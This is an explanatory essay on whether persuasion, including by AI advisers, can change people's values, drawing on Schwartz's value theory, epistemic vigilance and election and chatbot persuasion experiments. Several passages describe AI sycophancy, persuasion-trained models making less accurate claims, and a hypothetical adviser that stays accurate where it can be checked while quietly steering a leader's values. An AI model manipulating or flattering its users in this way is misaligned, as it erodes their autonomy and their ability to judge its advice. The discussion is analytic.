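# Can persuasion change human values, even when the persuader is a superhuman AI?

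## What a value is and what counts as changing one

Persuasion is the attempt to change what other people think, want or do by communicating with them. Researchers have mostly studied its effect on opinions about things like taxes, candidates and vaccines. Many now study persuasion by large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Talking with a chatbot can shift a person's opinions, but whether it can change what they care about is a harder question, partly because people use the word "values" for several different things. The question matters most for people with great power, because what they care about affects millions of others.

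Suppose a head of government consults the same AI system every day for ten years. She uses it to summarise the morning's intelligence reports, estimate what a budget will do, and think through how to handle a minister she has stopped trusting. If she governs differently by the end, what has changed?

When a politician changes her mind, the change could be in her beliefs about facts, if she used to think that a neighbouring country was preparing for war and now thinks that it is only holding exercises. It could be in her attitudes. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular thing, such as a policy or a candidate, and hers has changed if she came to office opposing conscription and now supports it. She may also weigh the values she already holds differently. For example, she may always have cared about both security and personal freedom, but when they clashed over police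 powers she used to side with freedom, and now she sides with security. Or the values themselves may have changed. A value is a general aim that a person treats as important across situations, such as security, loyalty or personal success. If loyalty once guided how she treated her party, her allies abroad and her oldest friends, and now counts for little with any of them, then one of her values has changed, and a list of her policies would not show it.

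From outside, a change in a person's values is easy to confuse with a change in their beliefs or policies. A leader who hears every morning that a neighbouring country is arming may come to support conscription because her beliefs have changed, while her aims stay the same. She could also keep all her policies but lose her original reasons for them. An "AI-reshaped ruler" is a person who holds great power and whose values have changed under the influence of the AI systems that advise them. The term excludes a leader whom the system has only misinformed or persuaded to adopt a policy.

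### Schwartz's circle

Psychologists who measure values use Shalom Schwartz's theory most often. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2003) defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Values are tied to feeling, so people who value independence despair when they cannot protect it. They are also broader than attitudes, which each concern one object. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, in sport and among strangers.

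Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values rest on similar motives, and values on opposite sides conflict. Achievement conflicts with benevolence, for example, because someone who pursues personal success will often have less time for people who need help. Achievement and power are neighbours, and success and social power tend to reinforce each other. The ten values fall into four larger groups, which form two pairs of opposites.

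| Group | Values in it | What they stress | Opposite group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation | independent thought and action, new experience | conservation |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | order, self-restraint, resistance to change | openness to change |
| Self-enhancement | power, achievement | one's own success and standing over others | self-transcendence |
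| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | the welfare of people close by (benevolence) or of all people and nature (universalism) | self-enhancement |

Hedonism, the tenth, sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. Schwartz reports that he found the same basic arrangement in samples from 67 countries. People still pursue competing values, Schwartz (2022) notes, but through different acts, at different times and in different settings.

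The circle predicts what a real change in values should look like. If security becomes more important to the head of government, conformity and tradition should tend to rise with it, and stimulation should fall. *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, 2016) followed 270 young adults over eight years and found that the changes in their values fit this pattern. A jump in a single score while related values stay put looks more like noise, or a change of attitude that the questions happened to catch.

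Attitudes partly reflect values. In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz compared the values of more than 35,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, a large cross-national poll, with their views on whether gay people should be free to live as they wish. Agreement was lower among people who gave weight to tradition and conformity and higher among those who gave weight to universalism and hedonism. But a value can't safely be inferred from a single attitude. Schwartz gives the example of a survey question that asks people to choose the most important goal for their country. Someone who picks freedom of speech is probably tolerant, but might instead be an intolerant member of a fringe group who fears the government.

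Schwartz's theory complicates the fourfold division above. It holds that people everywhere recognise the same ten values and differ in how they rank them. An adviser would therefore never have to give anyone a new value, only reorder the ones they already have. The difference between weighing old values differently and having different values is then a matter of breadth and duration. Probably the most workable criterion is that a person's values have changed when their order has changed across many parts of life and stays changed after the conversations stop.

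### How the questionnaire works

Schwartz designed the Portrait Values Questionnaire to measure people's values without telling them that values are the topic. It consists of short portraits of imaginary people, such as a man who finds it important to be rich or a woman who wants justice for everybody, including people she has never met. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-step scale from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and researchers infer the respondents' values from the answers. The European Social Survey version, documented by GESIS, a German social-science institute, has 21 portraits, and Schwartz estimates that it takes five or six minutes. A later revision has 57 portraits and splits the ten values into nineteen.

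People use answer scales differently. One respondent may see herself in nearly every portrait and another in almost none, even if they rank their values identically. Researchers commonly correct for this by subtracting each person's average answer from her scores. The corrected scores show her value priorities, meaning the relative weight she gives to competing values when she answers. Because these scores are relative, a rise in one lowers the others, even if she cares about those other things exactly as much as before.

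People may only pay lip service to the values they report, but Schwartz replies that the scores match how people behave. In a small Israeli comparison, 47 economics students averaged 3.54 on power and 36 humanities students averaged 2.66, on a six-point scale. This supports his reply, but only for students. The survey also measures how much tradition matters to someone but not which tradition, so it could miss some of the effects of long influence. A leader who changed religions and became equally devout in the new one might give the same answers before and after.

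### Priorities of the moment and the lasting hierarchy

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, distinguish value traits (what matters to a person in general) from value states (what matters to her at a particular time and in a particular context). To measure the states, they asked 374 people, seven times a day for a week, what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes and how important each of nine values had been to them while they did it. A person who ranks benevolence highly acts on it more readily when an occasion comes up, but she does not act on it all day.

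A ten-minute conversation can shift people's momentary priorities without changing their lasting value hierarchy. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, gave 200 American adults three dilemmas, such as whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay in a preferred one with a partner. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice and answered a third of the 57 portraits. For the second dilemma, three groups of 50 first talked it over with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think, and never to recommend anything or advocate any value. The control group read a fixed AI-written text instead. Right after the conversations, people gave more relative weight to personal aims, and self-enhancement accounted for nearly all of the change. By the third dilemma, which involved no AI, the difference from the control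 group had disappeared.

A single measurement right after the chat can't distinguish a lasting change in values from a passing one, because a respondent who feels a little more ambitious than usual ticks the same box as one who has become an ambitious person. Anyone who had relied on that measurement could have wrongly concluded that ten minutes with a chatbot changes people's values. Telling the two apart requires measuring before the conversation and again well after it, preferably in a different setting.

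A passing change still matters for the head of government. Rahman and colleagues point out that people tend to choose according to the values that are active at the time. If she makes decisions with the adviser's text in front of her, she could base them on slightly shifted priorities every working day for ten years, even if her answers to a questionnaire on holiday never changed. The typical session in the trial lasted 29 minutes, and Rahman and colleagues leave it to longer studies to test whether such daily shifts would add up.

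A person's lasting hierarchy of values can also change without an adviser. Schwartz argues that people come to care more about values their circumstances allow them to pursue and less about values their circumstances block, except that power and security gain importance under threat or hardship. Ten years in office would probably reorder a leader's priorities even if she had taken all her advice from civil servants. To attribute the change to the AI system, one would need some idea of how her values would have developed without it, and a single leader has no control group. According to *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, values that matter greatly to a person are also generally much more stable than values that matter less to them.

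### Reading the measures

A persuasion effect is the average change in answers that a message or conversation causes, compared with a control group, and is usually measured in percentage points. If people who talked with a persuader average 62 on a 0–100 scale of agreement, and similar people who discussed a neutral topic average 50, the effect is 12 points. A small shift by everyone or a large shift by a few can produce the same average, so a 12-point effect does not mean that 12 people in a hundred changed sides.

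Cohen's d is the difference between groups divided by the spread of individual scores, which makes results on different scales comparable. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. In the trial by Rahman and colleagues, people who had talked with ChatGPT moved 0.43 points further towards personal aims than the control group. The trial used a variant of d that takes the spread from before the conversation, which was 0.84, so d was 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 would put the average treated person above roughly 69 per cent of the control group.

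Persistence is the share of a persuasion effect that remains after a stated time. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 12.9 points just after conversations with AI systems and 1.9 points among the same people five to ten months later. They report that 14 per cent of the effect persisted.

Rank-order stability is the correlation between people's scores at two dates. A correlation of 1 means that everyone kept their place relative to others. Vecchione and colleagues found an average of 0.69 between the first and second rounds of their survey, four years apart, and 0.77 between the second and third. When students in Israel and Germany filled in the questionnaire twice, two weeks apart in one country and six in the other, the correlations for single values ranged from 0.62 to 0.88, so some of the apparent change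 over four years is measurement error. The measure also misses shifts that everyone shares, which matters more for AI. If everybody's score for security rose by one point, nobody would change places and the correlation would still be 1. We would therefore have to look at average scores as well to detect the effect of a single AI system that advised a whole population and pushed everyone equally far in one direction.

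### What "superhuman persuader" means

A superhuman persuader is one that persuades people more than the best human persuaders do under the same conditions. A system could meet this definition and still fail to persuade most of the people it talks to. Hackenburg and colleagues measured superhuman persuasion in text conversations between strangers with a median length of 14 minutes, where AI systems were more persuasive than humans including champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

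People also use the term for an adviser that one person consults in private for years, that she trusts, and that has a long record of what she finds convincing. Nobody has measured how persuasive such an adviser would be, and it is unclear what "the same conditions" would mean in that case. The fair comparison would be with the best human confidant over the same years. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their persuaders were strangers, whereas an existing relationship can make a message unusually effective. Expectations about the skill itself have also varied. *slightly super persuasion will do*, a post on LessWrong, includes a guess that superhuman mathematics would arrive long before superhuman persuasion, because the human mind was heavily optimised for persuading others. The writer partly withdraws the guess because language models already seemed somewhat persuasive.

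There are two opposing views of the ten-year case. On the first, an adult's core values are too well defended for any persuader to move them much. People have epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which they judge whether to believe a speaker and a message, and they have decades of habits, loyalties and commitments that a conversation does not touch. A better talker changes some opinions, but most of them drift back. On the second, short conversations between strangers are the wrong place to look. Over ten years, a trusted adviser has many small chances to choose what a person hears about, which considerations come first and which of her inclinations to encourage. By the end, she may hold different values without having lost a single argument about loyalty or freedom.

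## Theory: why people are hard to persuade, and whether AI is an exception

The view that adults' values are well defended gets much of its support from a theory of how listeners decide what to believe. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms that guard them against misinformation from other people. They draw on philosophy, linguistics and psychology, and call several of their assumptions rather speculative. Their theory is about beliefs and applies only partly to values.

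### Why listeners can't believe everything

Listeners want true and relevant information, while speakers want to produce some effect in the listener, which a falsehood sometimes does better than the truth. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would gain by lying whenever their interests differed from the listener's, which happens often. Listeners would be worse off for listening and would eventually stop, and speakers would then have no reason to talk. Since people talk all the time, listeners must be able to judge whom to trust well enough that communication benefits both sides on average. Honest mistakes are a smaller problem, because other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things that we don't.

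Sperber and colleagues compare this to walking down a crowded street. People trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly unconsciously, and become more alert when someone behaves oddly.

The main rival view is that people believe first and doubt later. The psychologist Daniel Gilbert showed participants statements about words in Hopi, a Native American language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and then told them whether each statement was true. When he distracted them at that moment, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that people have no use for knowing that a Monishna is not a star, so they don't bother to doubt it. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov repeated the experiment with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and the automatic acceptance disappeared.

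### What listeners check

Some checks concern the source. A reliable informant has the information (competence) and intends to share it honestly (benevolence). Even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind, and four-year-olds expect a dishonest informant to say false things. Adults can vary their trust by topic and situation. In one of the paper's examples, Joan is a reliable source on Japanese prints except when she has one of her own to sell.

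Sorting people this finely takes effort, so we often rely on a quick general impression. In one study, trustworthiness ratings of faces seen for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People are also bad at spotting lies from someone's manner, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. Track record and motive are therefore more useful evidence.

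Listeners also check the message itself. Understanding a sentence brings some related beliefs to mind, and the listener notices if the sentence conflicts with them. If it does, her response depends on how much she trusts the speaker and how firmly she holds the belief. She dismisses a drunk who reports a white elephant around the corner. If she guessed that a man was in his early twenties and he says he is 29, she corrects her guess. If she is confident in both the speaker and her belief, she has to become less confident in one of them. A speaker she doesn't trust can still persuade her with an argument, because she can see for herself that the conclusion follows from things she accepts.

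These checks protect values less well than they protect beliefs. If the AI adviser told the head of government that loyalty does not matter, she would notice the clash and probably reject the idea. But it could instead accurately describe case after case in which her loyalty to particular people had harmed the country. Each statement would pass both kinds of check, and after some years she might care less about loyalty. The checks also work only on what she hears, so they give little protection against an adviser that leaves things out.

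### Mercier's case against gullibility

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist who co-wrote *Epistemic Vigilance*, developed the theory further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. *How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) gives an evolutionary argument that reasonably well-adapted humans should not accept harmful messages out of undue deference. *Not Born Yesterday* adds many examples of failed mass persuasion. Medieval priests despaired of peasants who ignored Christian precepts, Nazi propaganda did not even get Germans to like the Nazis, and campaign flyers and automated calls have almost no net effect on American presidential elections.

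In *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, a Reason magazine article on the book's argument, Mercier compares the evolution of human communication to the evolution of diet. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, while rats and humans will try almost anything and so had to become more careful about what they eat. Likewise, other primates respond to a few fixed signals, while humans became open to almost any message and more vigilant at the same time. If so, someone whose higher reasoning is disrupted should fall back on the older, more conservative state and become more stubborn. If human communication had instead evolved as an arms race between persuaders' tricks and listeners' defences, a tired or confused person should lose the newest defences and become gullible.

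Mercier uses the supposed brainwashing of American prisoners in the Korean War as a test case. Of about 4,400 captives, 23 chose to go to China when the war ended, roughly half a per cent. He thinks probably none of them had really converted, because they had collaborated in the camps and feared courts martial at home. He adds that interrogators who wear suspects down with sleep deprivation do worse than those who build trust and talk with them.

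Mercier describes three kinds of false belief that spread. Some are intuitive: the ground looks flat, and injecting a healthy child with something related to a disease seems unwise. Others stay cut off from the rest of a person's thinking. Most people who accused Hillary Clinton's aides of running a child abuse ring in a pizza restaurant did nothing more than leave it one-star reviews. Such beliefs can still lead to violence, however. Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?* recounts how one believer stormed the restaurant with an assault rifle. The third kind serves behaviour that people already had reasons for. A mob that wants to attack a minority finds a rumour of atrocities useful, and extravagant praise of an autocrat spreads where obeying him is prudent.

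This explains a lot about mass persuasion, where one message goes out to many people who have little reason to trust the sender, but it leaves room for smaller influences. Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of *Not Born Yesterday* agrees that people who respond to minor cues are not gullible, since it hardly matters which of two identical toothpastes they buy. But it points out that manipulators can still exploit such responses. A leader's choice between security and freedom could be just as closely balanced, and it would matter far more.

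In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, Mercier (2021) says that people reject messages that clash with their beliefs "unless the source of the message has earned our trust" or gives good arguments. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*, he says that in dozens of experiments people changed their minds in the expected direction when they got a good argument or heard from an authority they trusted, though perhaps less than one would like.

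So the theory predicts that people will reject implausible messages from strangers but listen to a source that has been right for years and seems to wish them well, such as a good adviser. Mercier's evidence is about strangers, and it doesn't show that a trusted AI adviser couldn't change a leader much over ten years.

Strong trust can even stop people from judging content critically. Sperber and colleagues discuss gurus and religious leaders whose reputations have grown far beyond anything their followers could verify. When such a figure says something a follower would normally reject, the follower often assumes he has misunderstood it and asks the authority what it means. Sperber and colleagues also argue that people trusted Google in 2010, without knowing how it ranked pages, because they had seen it work and still looked critically at the pages it found. Someone who asks a chatbot for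 a finished answer often skips that critical look.

### Maynard's hypothesis about AI

Even a new AI system might get some of the trust that a human adviser has to earn. In *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026), Andrew Maynard of Arizona State University suggests that chatbots may get past epistemic vigilance without deceiving anyone. He starts from the cues people use to judge each other. A person who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually thought about it. Someone who listens patiently to your problem is giving up time, which suggests they care. Someone with nothing to gain from your decision has little reason to mislead you.

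A language model is fluent and attentive, and has no evident stake in what the user decides, but these traits require no effort or sacrifice from it. Maynard calls them "honest non-signals" because the system really has them, but they do not carry the information they would in a person.

People know how to discount claims that are easy to make, such as an advertisement calling its product the best, but this skill may not carry over to chatbots. Maynard thinks that people discount advertisements because they can see that the claim took little effort and that the advertiser wants their money. A chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, fits the user's own question and comes with no visible motive. The company behind the chatbot may well have a motive, but the user is not talking to the company.

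He describes four ways in which this could weaken vigilance.

- **Fluency without understanding.** People tend to judge statements that are easy to process as more likely to be true. Earlier experiments found this even among people who knew the right answer, and even after a warning. A language model's false statements read as smoothly as its true ones.
- **Warmth and competence without stakes.** Together these make a person look like a trustworthy expert. A human expert would also have a reputation to lose, and would say when a question fell outside her field.
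- **Handing over evaluation.** People have always used notes and calculators to save effort. A user who asks a chatbot whether an argument is any good, or whether a source deserves belief, hands over the checking itself.
- **Sycophancy.** Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. The resulting flattery involves no scheming, so it may lack the signs by which people recognise a flatterer.

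There is some evidence for the third. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that effect even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. Distrust of other people may add to it. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust", in which people who find human advisers biased or unreliable turn to AI as more neutral or competent. A head of government who has stopped trusting one of her ministers is in that position, and she will probably come to distrust others.

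Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more exposed than others, partly because they use AI more. They may be confident that they would notice a problem, but watch for the wrong kind. For example, a programmer might catch every invented function name without noticing that the AI has changed which solutions he considers. Sophisticated users may also come to experience the AI's output as part of their own thinking, and they may be better at finding reasons for what they already believe. In studies by Dan Kahan and colleagues, people who were better with numbers disagreed more along political lines when they interpreted data. Maynard says that he has not established any of this, and that experience might equally make expert users better judges of AI.

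His larger concession is that much of human vigilance is learned. People became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may learn how much weight to give a machine's fluency. He expects his mechanisms to be weaker when users have been warned, are making a decision they know is important, know the subject well, compare several sources, or get clear feedback about errors. A head of government would have several of these protections when deciding on a budget, but fewer when asking an AI whether she is being too hard on an old friend.

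Maynard himself calls the paper hypothesis-generating. Researchers could test its hypothesis by giving people equally fluent texts from humans and from AI, then checking whether readers find the AI texts more credible than their accuracy warrants, and less credible when they include hedges. They could compare how often people notice flattery from a chatbot and from a person. They could also follow users for months to see whether they evaluate the AI's output less over time. If experienced users matched their trust to a system's accuracy without outside feedback, that would count strongly against the hypothesis.

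Kubsch and Maynard also disagree about where vigilance would fail. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, holds that readers always check a message quickly and automatically against what they already know, but may let confident prose override any doubt this raises. On Maynard's account, the doubt may never arise. Training people to take their doubts seriously would help only if they have them. Kubsch says that nobody has yet tested people's disposition to act on their doubts where it matters most, when the AI is confidently wrong.

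### What happens without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how people learn to trust an AI adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers instructed the assistant to always, half the time or never argue for the right answer.

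When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right assistant 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, the always-right assistant persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent, so they did not learn over five conversations that the always-wrong assistant was unreliable.

Participants relied heavily on the assistant from the start and cut back only when they saw it fail. In a further experiment with feedback, they followed AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human ones 65 per cent, and a good track record helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. Arguments for true answers were more persuasive than arguments for false ones only among people who had been very confident in their first answer. That fits the theory of vigilance, since checking a claim against existing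 beliefs does little for someone with no firm belief on the matter, but it makes the theory less reassuring.

People with a high need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, resisted best, which counts against the idea that sophisticated users are more exposed. But flattery was the tactic most closely associated with success, as one would expect from Maynard's account of sycophancy. The participants in the first experiment were students answering quiz questions in a single session, with little reason to care about being right, so the exact percentages may not apply to a politician running a country. The effect of missing feedback matters more here, because questions about values have no answer key.

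### Does evolution set a ceiling on persuasion?

Some people think that no persuader, however intelligent, could do much better than the best humans. Persuading others and seeing through their attempts at persuasion have helped people survive and have children for as long as there have been human groups, so natural selection should have pushed both skills close to their limits. A second argument is that persuasion leaves limited room for skill, because results depend heavily on mood, timing and luck. On this view it is less like chess, where the best players beat everyone else, and more like noughts and crosses, where a brilliant player does no better than a competent one. Famous politicians usually rose to power once, in one country at one moment, and nobody knows whether they could have done it elsewhere.

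The argument about selection is weaker than it seems, because evolution improves a skill only within the limits of a body. Animals have been under selection for running for hundreds of millions of years, yet a motorcycle is faster than a cheetah. Human persuaders forget what they said months ago, get tired and irritable, and can hold only one conversation at a time. Selection hasn't removed these limits, and an AI system doesn't share them.

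The argument also depends on the arms race that Mercier rejects. If listeners had evolved mainly to block persuaders, even the best persuader might gain very little. If they evolved to be open to sources that deserve belief, they will resist little when a source seems to deserve it, and a persuader can do well by being useful and accurate for a long time. Good friends would then persuade people fairly easily while strangers would struggle to, which is roughly what we see.

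The simplest version of the ceiling, that AI can't be more persuasive than the best humans, is already hard to defend, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters in short text conversations. Some defenders of the ceiling would accept a weaker version, that the systems are only slightly above the human maximum and will stay there, and this may be true.

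Even an AI that persuaded each person only slightly better than a good human aide could matter, because a company can run the same system in thousands of offices at once. Its advantage would come from doing ordinary things more often and more consistently, rather than from a new technique. It could use ten years of conversations with a head of government to identify which considerations had persuaded them before, answer questions at three in the morning, and gently raise the same point for the fortieth time. A devoted human aide can do some of this, but only for one person and for a while.

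The unpredictability of human affairs is a better reason for doubt. A system might be unable to predict where ten years of influence would lead, because illness, elections, scandals and grandchildren would also change the head of government. But that limits control more than influence, since her values could still change a great deal in a direction that nobody chose. People also adapt, and a public that had watched one leader fall under the sway of a chatbot would presumably become warier. The ceiling argument is fairly convincing against the idea that an AI could convert an unwilling opponent with a few well-chosen sentences, but it has little bearing on how an AI could influence a willing user over many years.

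### How far earned trust should extend

People often extend trust from one kind of question to another, and some of this is reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much trust should carry over.

Suppose the head of government thinks that her AI adviser is either excellent, and right on 95 per cent of the questions she can check, or mediocre, and right on 70 per cent. She gives each possibility an even chance. Over several months she checks 20 of its answers, and all 20 prove right. Bayes' rule says to multiply the old odds by how much more likely the evidence is under one possibility than under the other:

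new odds = 1 × (0.95 ÷ 0.70)²⁰ ≈ 449 to 1

She should now be about 99.8 per cent confident that the adviser is excellent on checkable questions. Even if she had started out only 10 per cent confident, she would now be 98 per cent confident.

She then asks whether to put loyalty to an old ally above her promise to voters. She can't look up the answer. Say that advice on values is sound if she would still endorse it after long reflection, with full information and some time away from the adviser. Her confidence that it is sound should be:

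P(sound) = P(excellent) × P(sound if excellent) + P(mediocre) × P(sound if mediocre)

The 20 correct answers change only her estimate of whether the adviser is excellent or mediocre. How much that matters depends on how closely factual skill is linked to soundness on values, which she has to judge for herself.

| Her assumption about the link | P(sound if excellent) | P(sound if mediocre) | Trust on values before the 20 checks | Trust on values after |
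|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Weak | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

If reliability on facts is only weakly linked to reliability on values, the record that raises her trust from 50 to 99.8 per cent on facts should raise it only from 50 to 60 per cent on values. Another thousand correct answers would not take it past 60. But people don't naturally keep separate estimates for facts and values. Sperber and colleagues note that we often settle for an overall impression of trustworthiness, and a leader who did that would trust advice about loyalty almost as much as a budget forecast.

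The link between accuracy and goodwill may be fairly strong for some human advisers. A friend who has been careful and truthful for twenty years, sometimes against her own interests, has given evidence about her character as well as her knowledge. Goodwill is harder to infer with an AI system. An adviser that serves the leader's own aims and one that slowly steers her towards someone else's might both be right on 95 per cent of the questions she can check. In that case, 20 correct answers multiply the odds that she has the first adviser rather than the second by (0.95 ÷ 0.95)²⁰, which is 1, so they don't help her tell which one she has. A patient manipulator would take care to be accurate wherever she could check. The steering could also be unintended, since training could produce a system that is accurate about facts and flattering about values.

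Easy factual questions cause a similar problem. If an excellent adviser gets 99 per cent of them right and a mediocre one 98 per cent, 20 correct answers raise a listener's confidence that her adviser is excellent only from 50 to 55 per cent.

She could ignore the adviser's record and judge its arguments on their merits, as Mercier would recommend. That works as long as sound conclusions tend to come with better arguments. Suppose an ordinary adviser can make a convincing case for a sound conclusion 60 per cent of the time and for an unsound one 20 per cent of the time. Finding a case convincing then triples the odds that the conclusion is sound. If a superhuman persuader can make a convincing case for 95 per cent of sound conclusions and 90 per cent of unsound ones, being convinced multiplies the odds by only about 1.06. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues more generally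 that if AI becomes extremely persuasive without becoming reliably truthful, people lose much of their justification for beliefs they reached through argument.

The calculation also assumes that her standard for sound advice stays fixed. She can check a budget forecast against the actual deficit, which doesn't depend on what the adviser told her. But when she looks back after five years and asks whether its advice about loyalty was good, she judges by values that the adviser may have helped to shape. The more it has changed her, the better its old advice will look. For an independent check, she would need something the adviser had not influenced, such as an account of her priorities written before she started using it, or the opinion of an old friend who has never used it.

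## Experiments on opinions, with human and AI persuaders

The theory of vigilance predicts that strangers will struggle to persuade people who already have a view. Election campaigns are a good test because they spend large sums trying to do this, and researchers can randomly choose which voters a campaign contacts and compare them with the rest.

### Campaigns, advertisements and doorstep conversations

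Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, pooled 40 earlier field experiments on campaign letters, phone calls, advertisements and visits, and ran nine more. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before an American general election had an average effect on candidate choice of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The margin of error runs from slightly below zero to about half a point.

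Kalla and Broockman ran their own studies with an organisation that canvasses door to door. Voters first took an online survey with dozens of questions on many subjects, so that they would be unlikely to connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then spoke to them face to face, using either a script about the candidates or a placebo script. With these studies added, visits and phone calls close to a general election had an average effect of 0.58 points, still indistinguishable from zero.

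The same organisation's canvassers did persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, where they raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. Kalla and Broockman attribute the difference from general elections mainly to party labels. All the candidates in a primary belong to one party, so the label doesn't help voters choose. In a general election most voters follow the label, and by the last weeks they have also heard both sides' arguments. Campaigns on ballot measures, which also have no party labels, moved votes by 3.2 points on average.

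Campaigns could also move voters early in a general election, but the effect did not last. In late August 2016, canvassing raised support for Ohio's Democratic Senate candidate by 0.12 standard deviations, but the effect was no longer detectable by election day.

So voters seem harder to persuade when they have a loyalty that settles the question or hear someone argue the other side. A head of government has plenty of such loyalties and opposing voices on taxes or defence, but fewer on matters she discusses only with the AI.

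Perhaps average effects are small because each message works well on a few people and badly on others. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested this during the 2016 presidential election in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (2020). Over 29 weeks, they ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans, using 49 real campaign advertisements. Some participants watched a car insurance advertisement instead. The campaign advertisements moved ratings of the candidates by 0.049 points on a five-point scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

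Effects were similarly small for Democrats, Republicans and independents, for attacks and praise, and in contested and safe states. The largest estimate for any single advertisement in any week was 0.43 scale points, according to *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)*, which lists eight corrections that don't change the conclusions. Each week's samples were so small that a few estimates of that size would be expected by chance. The results count against the hope, or fear, that the right message for the right person has a large effect. But the experiments measured the effect of one more advertisement, straight after viewing, in a campaign that aired hundreds of thousands. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) studied actual votes instead, randomising where digital advertisements with more than 1.1 million impressions appeared. They also found a very small effect on the Democratic share of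 the vote.

Deep canvassing has a better record of lasting effects. A canvasser asks voters about a time when other people treated them badly for being different, listens without judging, and then asks them to connect it with the experience of a disliked group. In *Durably Reducing Transphobia* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla sent 56 canvassers to talk with 501 voters in Miami for about ten minutes each. The control group talked about recycling. Prejudice against transgender people fell and was still lower three months later.

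They later ran three experiments, reported in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), to find out which part of the conversation mattered. Canvassers who only gave arguments about unauthorised immigrants had no effect. Canvassers who gave the same arguments and also exchanged personal stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was a d of 0.08, which would put the average treated person above about 53 per cent of the control group. Views about who deserves fair treatment are much closer to values than views about a candidate are, so this is some evidence that views close to values can shift a little and stay shifted. It is less clear that listening caused the change, because Hackenburg and colleagues cite a recent large study in which high-quality, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

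Broockman and Kalla also tested much longer exposure than these brief contacts, in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. They recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, the conservative American channel, and offered 304 of them 15 dollars an hour to watch up to seven hours a week of its more liberal competitor CNN during September 2020. They used quizzes to check that these viewers were watching. By the end of the month, the CNN group knew more about stories that Fox had covered lightly, had somewhat different views on the pandemic and on voting by post, and were more likely to think that Fox would not report a mistake by Donald Trump. These viewers were committed partisans weeks before an election, a group that campaign contact hardly affects. When the payments stopped, most of the CNN group went back to Fox, and the effects largely faded.

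By the criterion adopted earlier, a change that fades when the exposure stops isn't a change of values. But if a leader never stops using her adviser, the change might last as long as she is in office.

### Which features make an AI persuasive

Kobi Hackenburg, Ben Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 British adults. They varied model size, training, instructions and the personal information the model received. Extra training that rewarded persuasive replies raised the effect by up to 51 per cent, and instructions about which strategy to use raised it by up to 27 per cent. The most persuasive strategy was to give the person a lot of facts and evidence. Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase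 in the computing power used to train them.

Personalisation added less than half a point on average, which surprised people who expected AI to persuade by exploiting each person's psychology. The result fits the advertising results, since tailoring a message gains little when people respond to it in similar ways. But the models usually had only a few survey answers about each person and one short conversation. Only studies of repeated use can show whether knowing more would help.

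The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, presumably because a model that must keep producing facts eventually runs short of true ones.

### AI against the best human persuaders

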